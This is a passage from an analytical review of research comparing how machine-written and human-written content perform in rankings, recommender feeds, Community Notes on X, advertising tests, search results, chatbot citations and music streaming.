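Whether real machine text is more like case A or case B depends on its best items, and most comparisons report only averages. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. In that study, OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 student answers in a programming course. Each assistant covered 30 answers, so there were 90 machine messages and 270 human ones. Three of the researchers scored each message out of 10 without knowing who wrote it, using criteria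 such as whether it identified a mistake and avoided giving away the answer.

The model's messages averaged 8.50 points. The human assistants' messages averaged about 7.9, with individual assistants' averages ranging from 5.97 to 9.63. About 79% of the machine messages scored at least 8, compared with 62% of the human ones. If a feed drew on equal numbers of each and showed only messages that scored at least 8, the machine share would be 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.62), or 56%.

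A cutoff that most messages pass is very different from a selective feed, and the model might not keep its lead under a stricter cutoff. The best assistant lost only 11 points over 30 messages, so at least 19 of them were perfect, while the model lost an average of 1.5 points per message. Most students would have received better feedback from the model than from a randomly chosen assistant, but a system that could pick the best message for each student might often have picked a human one.

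This looks like case A, but the evidence is limited. The assistants' scores varied more, partly because some assistants wrote poor messages. The lowest-scoring one typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution. A selective feed would discard such messages, so they widen the spread of scores without affecting the share. Case A also requires machine items to be scarce among the very best, and a scale that stops at 10 can't measure how much better the best messages are than a merely faultless one.

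The human messages also came from nine people, while the machine messages came from one model with one prompt. A real feed contains the work of many models and many people prompting them, so its machine-written content would probably vary more in quality.

Length explains some of the model's lead over the typical assistant. The model's messages averaged 61 words, while seven of the nine assistants averaged between 18 and 37. Longer feedback tended to score higher, although the correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant with only ten writers. The best assistant averaged 65 words, so comparing the model with that assistant is fairer.

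Other comparisons with strong human writers have mixed results. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Balse and colleagues in which assistants ranked explanations of programming errors without knowing the source. GPT-3.5's explanations had an average rank of 2.48, compared with 2.45 for the best of five assistants (lower is better). Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Steiss and colleagues in which trained educators gave modestly better feedback on essays than GPT-3.5 on four of five criteria.

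These studies compare good human work with ordinary machine output, not with the best of many machine drafts. The models are also old, and better methods can change the result, as fine-tuning did for the expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

### Search pools filled with machine pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a growing supply of machine-written pages. For each of 1,000 queries, they collected ten web pages through Google's search service and added 20 machine-written pages one at a time. In one version, a small GPT-5 model, acting as a search-marketing specialist, combined the Google pages into new articles that used their distinctive keywords. In the other, it wrote misleading pages without seeing the Google pages. BM25 and the same GPT-5 model each ranked the pool. The table shows the percentage of the top ten results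 that were machine-written as the machine-written share of the pool grew.

| Machine pages and ranker | 33% of pool | 50% of pool | 67% of pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing pages, BM25 | 43 | 68 | 81 |
| Marketing pages, language model | 45 | 76 | 80 |
| Misleading pages, BM25 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Misleading pages, language model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Most of the machine pages' 81% share of the top ten comes from supply. They made up 67% of the pool, so a ranker with no preference would have given them 67% of the top ten. BM25 showed about 8.1 of the 20 marketing pages and 1.9 of the ten originals, so a machine page was about twice as likely to appear as a human one. With the same supply, the language model gave misleading pages almost no exposure.

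The researchers also gave the marketing pages an advantage by building them from pages that Google had already ranked highly. A model judge found the right answer in 67% of the marketing pages, compared with 52% of the originals. Another model wrote the final answers from the top ten pages, and their accuracy stayed close to 70%.

BM25 only counts words, so the drop from 81% to 19% on the misleading pages must come from differences in wording or length, perhaps the missing keywords. The language model may have detected errors, but the pages it ranked differed in the same ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of falsehoods from the effect of wording and length.

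### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, what the system shows now affects what it can show later. Suppose creators copy whatever they see, so the machine share of supply in each round equals the machine share of exposure in the previous one. The ratio of machine to human items is then multiplied by a/h every round. Starting from equal supply with a cutoff of 2, machine items in case B take 70% of places, then 84%, then 93%. In case A they take 1.5% and then almost disappear. Either kind of text can therefore crowd out the other at the same win rate.

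Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran one of the best-known simulations of such a loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They started with 800 questions and a collection of human-written passages. In each of ten rounds, five language models each wrote a passage of about 100 words for every question, which added 4,000 passages to the collection per round. From the second round on, the models read the top five search results before writing. By the end, human passages made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

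The assumed supply of machine text accounts for much of that figure. After one round there were five machine passages per question, so human text was almost guaranteed at least 90% of the top 50. After ten rounds there were 50 machine passages per question, enough to fill every place, and the researchers had added no new human text. A passage written to answer a question should outrank most passages in a general collection, which are about something else. Even a ranker with no bias towards machine text would probably have produced a steep decline in the human share.

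The first round is more informative about rankers, because the supply of machine passages was small and the same for all of them. Machine passages took 20% to 58% of the top five places under BM25, depending on the set of questions, and 81% to 86% under BGE, a neural retriever. Chen and colleagues note that this could reflect either a bias or the relevance of the passages. When they had the models argue for wrong answers, the machine passages still took 49% to 63% of the top five under BGE. The near-total suppression of misleading pages in the search-pool simulation therefore doesn't hold for every ranker.

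Two filters slowed the decline without stopping it. One removed results that shared too much wording, which kept a little more human text in the top five. The other used a detector to remove passages that looked machine-written. On one set of questions, it kept the human share of the top five above 30% after ten rounds, but answers became less accurate, possibly because the detector also removed useful human passages. Both tests still assumed that only machines were publishing.

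Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, held supply equal and studied the effect of users' clicks. They had ChatGPT rewrite Amazon product descriptions in three categories, so that every product had one human and one machine version. A small panel showed no consistent preference between the versions. But when the researchers trained recommenders on the human descriptions and then offered them both kinds, the recommenders favoured the machine versions in 21 of 24 combinations of recommender and product category.

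They then simulated users and retrained the recommenders on the resulting clicks. The probability that a user looks at the item in position k was

k^(−η),

where a larger η means that users pay less attention to lower positions. In the main runs η was infinite, so users looked only at the top item. If a machine version was there, it got the click, entered the user's history and became training data for the next round.

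Relative Δ is negative when machine text scores higher. For health products, it started between −37% and +5%, depending on the recommender, and ended between −109% and −122%. By the end, the machine versions scored three to four times as high as the human ones. Recommendation accuracy also fell for all four recommenders in all three categories.

The simulated users couldn't scroll past a machine item they disliked, so the recommender received no signal that could correct its preference. Zhou and colleagues found that the preference grew similarly under three other models of clicking, so the growth doesn't depend entirely on users who see only one item. Earlier methods of correcting source bias reversed the preference, until human text dominated. When the researchers instead trained the recommender to give each description and its rewrite similar scores, the preference stayed much smaller,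 and in some cases close to zero.

Feedback can also narrow what AI assistants tell people. For *AI Search Collapse*, the search-marketing firm Graphite had language models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added those articles to the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up with essentially the same answer every time. After five rounds of a question about the best Twitch streamers, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained in the answers, which means much of the outcome was due to chance.

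Two of the three versions of this simulation assumed that the search system would retrieve the new articles. In the third, the articles had to compete with the original pages for retrieval, but nobody published anything else. The answers didn't collapse in a control without the model's own articles, which is evidence that the articles contribute to the collapse once a model reads them. But the control doesn't show how often a real search engine would retrieve them.

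These simulations fix the supply of text in advance, although creators would respond to what gets seen and what pays. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a theoretical paper, models creators who choose whether to use generative AI. At equilibrium, at least some creators use AI and none strictly prefers to write by hand, under every payment scheme the paper considers. Some may be indifferent, so human writing need not disappear. The result depends on every creator having access to the AI model, and it may not hold for writers who enjoy the work or whose readers pay for a particular person's voice.

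## Live tests on platforms

On a few platforms, researchers can observe how much machine-written text there is and how readers respond to it, rather than assuming both as they must in a simulation. The best-documented case is Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with links to sources, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note to everyone if the ratings satisfy a published rule. Since September 2025, outside developers have also been able to run bots that propose notes. By May 2026 bots were writing about half of the notes that X displayed, mainly because they proposed far more notes than human volunteers did. Raters only slightly preferred the bots' notes to human ones on the same posts.

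### How X decides which notes to display

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X doesn't simply display the notes with the highest averages. Its algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

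The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings. In practice, they correspond to political leaning, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters reject it, the note's slant can explain the ratings, so its helpfulness score stays near zero. If both sides like the note, slant can't explain the ratings, and the score rises. X displays the note once the score passes a threshold, which in effect takes at least ten ratings.

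The algorithm also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, so that a handful of enthusiastic ratings isn't enough. With the other terms held fixed, the score is

score = e × n / (n + c),

where e is how far the average rating exceeds what the other terms predict, n is the number of ratings and c is the strength of the pull. Suppose that c is 10 and e is 0.5. A note with 51 ratings then scores 0.42 and a note with 22 ratings scores 0.34, although raters liked both equally.

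### Machine and human notes on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own bot, which wrote notes on X posts from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note. The data include 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X tells raters when a bot wrote a note, so the comparison was not blind.

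X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the bot's. These rates don't reliably show which notes raters preferred, because the bot usually started late. X passes a post to bots only after enough users have flagged it, whereas people can write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of theirs before the bot wrote its own. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the bot's. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, the two kinds had similar numbers of ratings, and X displayed 22.8% of the human notes and 21.6% of the bot's. That comparison included only 190 of the bot's notes.

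Their main analysis avoids the final status and looks at individual ratings. It estimates how a rating depends on who wrote the note and on the rater's viewpoint, while allowing for differences between raters and between notes. If v is the rater's viewpoint, the bot's estimated advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 is

0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v².

Raters in the centre (v = 0) and on the left (v = −0.5) score the bot's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. On the right, at v = +0.5, the advantage is only 0.01, and beyond about 0.55 it becomes a disadvantage. Li and Bakker conclude that the bot's notes did better across the political spectrum. This is true of the group averages. Among right-leaning raters, 73% of ratings on the typical bot note were "helpful", compared with 67% on the typical human note. But the formula suggests that strongly right-leaning raters had little or no preference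 for the bot's notes, and X's rule requires support from both sides.

In a second analysis, the researchers kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that all the notes on a post had the same raters, and reran X's algorithm. The bot's notes scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. With only about eight ratings per note, few notes of either kind passed the threshold, and the difference in how many did was not statistically significant.

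A win rate can also be calculated from people who rated both a bot's note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these 21,978 comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. People rated the bot's note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%, so the bot's win rate is 54.4% without ties, or 51.3% if each tie counts as half a win for each side. The rating scale has only three levels, so some ties probably hide small preferences. It's also unclear which note each person read first, and the first may have influenced the rating of the second.

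Length doesn't seem to explain the bot's advantage. Its notes averaged 36 words and the human notes 27, but longer notes did not get significantly better ratings. Ease of reading is also an unlikely explanation, because the bot's notes were harder to read. Adjusting for length, number of links, reading difficulty, tone and toxicity reduced the advantage among centrist raters only from 0.104 to 0.088. Raters more often said the bot's notes had good sources (58% against 51% for human notes) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%).

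### Supply and acceptance

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from an American think tank, covers all the notes in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. In those seven months, 24 bots wrote 31,464 of 423,915 notes, or 7.4%. X displayed 18.0% of the bots' notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The formula for exposure share, with these figures as the supply and acceptance rates, gives the machine share of displayed notes as

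(0.074 × 0.180) / (0.074 × 0.180 + 0.926 × 0.089) = 13.9%.

The direct count is also 13.9%, or 5,673 of 40,791 displayed notes. This match does not independently confirm the calculation, because the acceptance rates come from the same count. With equal acceptance rates, the bots would have had 7.4% of the displayed notes, so their higher acceptance rate nearly doubled their share.

The share then rose quickly. Eight bots wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. An online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, put the peak at 58.8% on 5 May, though it also counts notes that a bot starts and people refine. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*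 that their bot alone wrote 41% of the notes in June and 52% of those displayed. It also accounted for 55% of all views of displayed notes, a direct measurement of exposure share that few other platforms make possible.

We can work backwards from the June figures to see how much of the rise came from acceptance. If a bot writes 41% of notes and 52% of displayed notes, its notes are

(52 / 48) / (41 / 59) = 1.56

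times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's. In R Street's data the ratio was 2.0. The comparison is rough because "everyone else" in June includes other bots, but nothing suggests that raters had become keener on machine-written notes. Meanwhile, the machine share of supply had risen from 7.4% to at least 41%.

Human writing can lose share without losing as much volume. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before the first bot joined. If bots still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, people wrote 48% of a total that was 1.86 times as large, or about 89% of the earlier number. The human share would then have fallen by about half, but the number of human notes by only about a tenth. Bots and people also seldom competed directly. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from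 bots and 30% only from people.

Bots and people compete for raters' time. In June, 54% of the notes still without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, effectively too few for X to display them. Miller and colleagues calculate that their bot's notes received only 22% of all ratings, partly because the bot deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

X's rules also make a bot's supply depend on its acceptance. X calculates a hit rate for each bot, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A bot with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500, so a small preference among raters can grow into a large difference in share. The exposure formula treats supply and acceptance as separate numbers, so using it to forecast share on a platform with a rule like this would be misleading.

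Even a displayed note may reach few of a post's readers. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. X's bot may have improved on this, since its note came first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Li and Bakker's bot usually came second.

### Which posts the bots choose

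R Street's acceptance rates, 18.0% for bots and 8.9% for people, are for notes on different posts. People can write notes on any post, and 17.6% of their notes said the post was not misleading. Bots can't submit notes of that kind. But even if X had displayed none of them, the acceptance rate for people's other notes would have been only about 10.9%.

The way bots find posts probably matters more. X gives them a queue of posts on which users have asked for a note or questioned a claim, and these are the posts where any note is most likely to succeed. In Li and Bakker's data, X displayed 18.0% of the human notes on posts that their bot selected from the queue, which is twice the general human rate and the same as the rate for bots in R Street's data. Most of the bots' apparent advantage may therefore come from the choice of posts, although the two samples cover different periods and the human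 notes had a head start.

Bots can also discard weak drafts before anyone rates them. In June, 682,889 posts appeared in the largest queue available to X's bot. The bot drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946. Programs trained on earlier ratings selected the posts and filtered the drafts, so raters compared heavily filtered machine writing with whatever volunteers chose to submit.

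R Street's category of human notes isn't purely human either, because it includes every account that didn't join through X's system for bots. According to Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup*, the most active contributor is tied to a company that automatically posts warnings about cryptocurrency scams. One such automated account wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year. Even if none of its notes were ever displayed, removing them would leave the acceptance rate for human notes below 10%, so this mislabelling can't explain the gap.

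The count of 50,000 comes from *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, November 2025), which was less favourable to the bots. It found their notes "not obviously better or worse" than human ones. Among rated notes, people seemed to find the two kinds helpful about equally often, although some bots did much better than others. The article covers only about two months, when bots had written few notes. Its findings may also be compatible with those of the R Street Institute, which found only a modest difference in individual ratings. A threshold can turn that into a large difference in how many notes pass.

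CJR also found serious mistakes. One bot wrote that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended. Another wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved that note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that was later deleted. Counts of displayed notes miss people who see unapproved notes this way.

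Bots also tend to correct things that don't need correcting. In R Street's data, "Note not needed" accounted for 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings on bots' notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some bots fact-checked jokes. X's rule can also keep accurate notes from appearing. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Both people and bots submitted corrections, but none gained enough agreement. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that raters with different views approved of the notes, which is related to accuracy but not the same.

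### Advertisements in feeds

Advertisers' tests measure clicks, which are closer than ratings to what a feed's ranker learns from. The largest study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), concerns images, so it is only indirect evidence about machine-written text. Its data came from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. Taboola had also built the image generator whose output the researchers evaluated, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

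The data come from the summer of 2023, when Taboola released the generator. Exner and colleagues looked for groups of "sibling" ads, which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, some with machine-made images and some with human-made ones. They found 1,186 groups, containing 4,633 ads. Overall, people clicked on 0.76% of the machine-made ads they were shown and 0.65% of the human-made ones.

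That difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings with each other. After they adjusted for other features of the advertisements, the estimated click rate was about 4% lower for machine-made images, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 6% higher. The raw figures are misleading because campaigns differ in both their click rates and their use of machine images. Suppose that viewers prefer neither kind of image, and that both kinds have a 1% click rate in campaign A and a 0.5% click rate in campaign B. If the campaigns are the same size, and machine images receive 80% of the views in A and 20% in B, the overall click rate will be 0.9% for machine images and 0.6% for human images.

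To see whether appearance mattered, the researchers asked five people to rate how machine-made each image looked. Among images that looked definitely human-made, the generated ones had a click rate about 33% higher than the human-made ones. Among images that looked definitely machine-made, the generated ones had a click rate about 21% lower. Viewers of the advertisements saw no label, so they may have been reacting to the look itself. But appearance was not randomly assigned. An image that looks artificial may also be badly composed or show garbled text, and the researchers could adjust only for the flaws they measured.

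Click rates also don't measure how often the platform showed each advertisement. Within the sibling groups, machine-made images received about 27% fewer views per day, if the published estimate uses natural logarithms. Exner and colleagues treat this as no difference because it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the gap is real, the platform showed machine-made images less often even though people clicked on them at about the same rate.

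The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that in a later field test on Google's advertising network, fully machine-made advertisements had a click rate 19% higher than those made by human experts. Human designs that a model had modified did no better than the originals and sometimes did worse. A newer generator and the choice of advertisements may partly explain why the result was more favourable than in the Taboola study.

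In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested text and images together. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The teams produced 11,024 advertisements, which independent raters scored for quality. The researchers then ran advertisements from both kinds of team on X, where the ads appeared about 4.9 million times.

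Raters gave higher scores to the text from human–AI teams and to the images from human–human teams. On X, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. Those with better-rated text tended to get more clicks, and those with better-rated images tended to cost less per click, but the paper's introduction describes these results as marginal and not statistically significant. The teams differed more clearly in output, with human–AI teams producing 50% more advertisements per worker. If equal numbers of people worked in each way and every advertisement received the same exposure, human–AI teams would produce 60% (1.5 / 2.5) of the advertisements shown, even if viewers had no preference. Their advertisements were also more alike, so a platform that limited near-duplicates might reduce that share.

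### What people say and what they click

Asking people which advertisements appeal to them can be a poor way to predict which ones they will click. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had language models write advertisements for a Guardian article, some for a general audience and some adapted to women, men, younger adults or older adults. They asked people in those groups which versions appealed to them and ran the same versions on Meta's platforms. In most groups, people said they preferred the general version, but it got no more engagement than the others. Older adults thought their peers would like one of the adapted versions, but it was the only one that significantly reduced engagement in that group.

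All of these advertisements were machine-written, so the experiment can't show whether people click more on human writing. But it weakens the case for using stated preferences to predict engagement.

In the Meta tests, a difference in engagement may come from the text or from who saw it. Meta's testing tool divides users into separate groups, one for each version, but its algorithm then selects which members of each group see the advertisement. It selects people it predicts will respond, and that prediction depends partly on the wording. In another experiment by El Fraihi and colleagues, wording alone shifted delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%. The combined effect of text and audience is relevant to how a text will do on Meta, but it can't show whether the same readers would prefer one text to the other.

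### Titles that few viewers notice

Machine-written text can change what people see even if they never read it. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a large short-video platform in Asia, where titles appear in small type in a corner of the screen. Viewers rarely notice the titles, but the recommender uses them to identify what a video is about. For two weeks in August 2023, about a million randomly chosen users could use titles suggested by a language model when they uploaded videos. About a million others had to write their own titles or leave them blank.

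Videos from users with access to the tool received 1.6% more valid watches (for most videos, a watch of at least seven seconds). Most of this gain came from videos that would otherwise have had no title. Only 60.7% of videos had one before the experiment, and the tool made a title 41.4% more likely. The recommender also became better at predicting which viewers would like, share or follow, which is consistent with the titles helping it match videos with viewers.

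The researchers estimate that videos lost 37.9% of their valid watches when the machine title replaced one the user would have written. This loss presumably applies to the smaller number of users who accepted a suggestion instead of writing a title themselves. It can't apply to every video that would have had a title, because those make up most of the platform's videos, and a loss of that size would have outweighed the gains elsewhere. The estimate is also less certain than the overall gain, because the researchers assigned access to the tool at random but couldn't directly observe which users would have written a title without it.

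Users who rewrote the suggested title more heavily got more valid watches. Each 10% drop in similarity between the suggested and final titles was associated with 9.8% more. Rewriting may have improved the titles, or the users who rewrote more may have made better videos.

This recommender favored videos with human titles, which is the opposite of what source bias in a ranker would predict. The human titles probably contained information that the model lacked. The model had only a few frames and any text in them, whereas the person who filmed the video knew where it was filmed, who was in it and why it might interest people. A model that rewrites a human passage already has the information in that passage.

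### Comparison with laboratory results

Live preferences for machine-written material are mostly small. Bots' notes won 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties, machine-made images roughly matched their human-made counterparts, and advertisements from human–AI teams did about as well as those from human teams. None of these comes close to the 79% preference for machine replies over doctors' replies on Reddit, or the 89% preference for machine-written product descriptions when language models did the choosing. One reason is that volunteers who write notes and advertisers who pay for clicks have more cause to take care than a doctor answering strangers for free. Another is that live raters and viewers don't have to choose between two texts, and a forced choice turns near-ties into wins for one side.

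The live and laboratory results agree more on style. Expert readers disliked machine-written literary prose until fine-tuning removed its usual mannerisms, and machine-made advertisements did best when they didn't look machine-made. The bots' notes are a partial exception, because they did slightly better than human notes even though raters knew a bot had written them. For a factual correction, neutral wording and good sources may matter more to raters than who wrote it.

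Laboratory experiments nearly always compare machine text with human text, but on platforms there is often no human text to compare. Many of the videos had no title before the tool supplied one, and 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note from a person. In these cases machine-written text gains exposure without displacing human text of the same kind. Laboratory experiments also don't test whether a text should exist at all, and the bots' notes did worst on that question.

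The live tests were too short to show whether people tire of machine-written material over years. The title experiment lasted two weeks, each Meta test three days and Li and Bakker's trial three months. The Taboola and title experiments used 2023 models. The tests also covered a narrow range of formats. A note of under 280 characters, a banner advertisement and a video title have little in common with a long article or a personal post. The note-writing bots were tuned to a particular set of raters, and an untuned model might do much worse with the same people.

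A random experiment on part of a platform can also misjudge what would happen if everyone used the tool. The videos with machine titles competed for viewers with the videos in the comparison group, so some of the extra 1.6% of watches may have come from people who would otherwise have watched the comparison videos. If every user had the tool, that part of the gain would disappear, because viewers' time is limited. To measure the effect on a whole feed, a platform would have to vary the supply of machine-written items across separate communities or regions and track what people in each one see and read.

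## Observed rankings and consumption of machine-written content

Without an experiment of that kind, outsiders can still count how much of what a search engine, chatbot or streaming service shows is machine-written. In most of these counts, the machine-written share is much smaller than it is in what publishers newly produce, so machine-written material has not yet crowded out human work in these systems. But the counts are weak evidence about which kind of content ranking systems favor, because the two shares usually describe different populations of pages and detectors make mistakes in both.

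### Google's results

Graphite, the search-marketing firm that simulated collapsing answers, has estimated both how much machine-written content is published and how much of it people see. For its 2026 estimate of the amount published, described in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran three AI detectors on them. The share of new articles that were mainly machine-written reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed at about half since early 2025.

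Machine-written articles made up a much smaller share of search results. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords in June 2025, kept the English-language articles and ran a different detector on them. Only 14% of the articles were mainly machine-written, and among those ranked first the share was 7%.

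Google's ranking could produce the gap between 50% and 14% without preferring human content, because the 50% describes new articles and the 14% describes articles of any age. Suppose that 28% of the articles in Google's results date from the period when half of new articles were machine-written, and that people wrote all the older ones. If Google treated both kinds identically, 28% × 50% = 14% of the results would be machine-written.

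Graphite also compared pairs of machine-written and human-written pages for the same keyword, and found that the human-written pages ranked higher on average. This comparison controls for differences between keywords but not between sites, and the human-written pages may have come from older or better-known sites.

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found a much gentler slope. In *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, Law (2026) used the company's detector to estimate how much of each page's text was machine-written. The table gives the results as percentages.

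| Position in Google | Average machine-text score | Pages scoring at least 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 30.9 | 11.7 |

The 27.1% figure is an average of page scores, not the share of pages that were machine-written. More than half of the pages in first position scored below 20%, and a few high scores pull up the average. Law started with a million pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026, but only about 150,000 were in Ahrefs's database and had enough text to score. The slope might be different for the other 85%.

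Comparing positions also leaves out pages that never rank. In a separate sample with one page per site, Law found that Google had indexed 49% of pages scoring below 20% and 40% of pages scoring at least 80%. Machine-written pages therefore seem to lose some exposure before Google ranks them.

Law also reports that pages with scores below 50% received two to three times as many impressions (appearances in someone's search results) as pages with higher scores. The lower-scoring groups contained about 1.8 times as many pages, so if the impression figures are totals and not averages per page, much of the gap comes from the number of pages.

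The top-ten figures have no matching measure of how much machine-written content was available to rank. The closest figure comes from the impressions sample, where about 20% of the 80,861 pages scored at least 80%, roughly twice the average share in the top ten. But that sample covers only sites whose owners shared their impressions data, and those sites may not be typical of the web.

Both firms have a commercial interest in these questions because their customers want to rank well. Academic researchers have since independently measured some of the same things.

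### Academic measurements of search and the web

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, so that a detector's mistake on one page matters less. The researchers labelled only sites with 15 usable pages of English prose, and in tests their method wrongly labelled 0.12% of human sites as mostly machine-written. Between February and August 2025, they entered 10,000 wikiHow article titles into Bing and collected the top 20 results. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, and appeared about as often.

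Whether Bing's 13.6% is high or low depends on which sites it is compared with. Of all the Common Crawl sites from 2020 to 2026 that He and Govindan classified, 7.3% were mostly machine-written, and Bing's share was nearly twice that. Among sites that first appeared in their sample in the first half of 2025, 25.0% were mostly machine-written, and Bing's share was only about half that. He and Govindan think the first difference probably reflects the dates of the samples, because newer sites are more often machine-written.

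The similar ranks also do not prove equal treatment, because they cover only sites that reached the top 20. Bing could have kept out many machine-written sites.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for detector error. They estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

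They also sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The score can be used to estimate how much time someone following links at random would spend on the site. Machine text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-scoring tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the highest-scoring tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

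These figures allow a rough estimate of exposure. The most central tier holds about 30% of all PageRank, the second 10%, the least central 21% and the other three 38%. Machine text appears on 13.2% of pages in the second tier, and its share rises steadily towards the edge of the web, so the share in those other three tiers must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%. Someone following links at random would therefore find machine text on 16% to 21% of the pages they visit, compared with 24% of pages overall. People don't browse at random. Still, this gap is far smaller than the one between Graphite's two figures, probably partly because both figures here describe the same archive.

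### Pages that chatbots cite

Graphite also turned 100 keywords in each of ten categories into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Of the articles each chatbot cited, 18% were mainly machine-written.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. The detector classified about 16% of these pages as machine-written, close to Graphite's figure. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot, with Perplexity at 9.4% and Gemini at 14.7%.

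ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it is the number of machine-written pages divided by all 10,453 sources that ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they could read about 73% of ChatGPT's sources, as they could with the rest, the figure would be about 10%.

All four chatbots received the same questions and could draw on the same web, so a difference as large as the one between Copilot and ChatGPT must come from how the systems search for and select sources. This difference could arise without any preference for machine prose, because a chatbot that relies more on official sources will cite less machine-written text regardless of style. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text appears on 5.8% of .gov pages and 29.5% of .com pages.

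### Music streaming and social networks

Upload and listening figures from the French music service Deezer show how far supply and exposure can diverge, though they concern audio and so are only indirect evidence about text. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that fully machine-made tracks made up 44% of daily uploads in April 2026 but only 1% to 3% of streams. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that by July they made up more than half of uploads, but their share of listening had not noticeably grown.

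Most of those streams were not even people listening. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of machine-made music in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically use bots to play tracks and collect royalties. If 85% is right, the machine share of genuine listening is

(0.15 × 1% to 3%) / 0.92 = 0.16% to 0.49%.

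Like Graphite's figures, this compares new items with a catalogue of all ages. Most listening may go to songs from before machine-made music existed. A fairer comparison would follow how often people played human-made and machine-made tracks uploaded in the same month.

Machine-made tracks can reach many people even if they account for a small share of listening. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports for Deezer that 57% of people have fully machine-made tracks in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. If everyone had 400 playlist tracks, and each track independently had a 1 in 500 chance of being machine-made, about 55% of people would have at least one.

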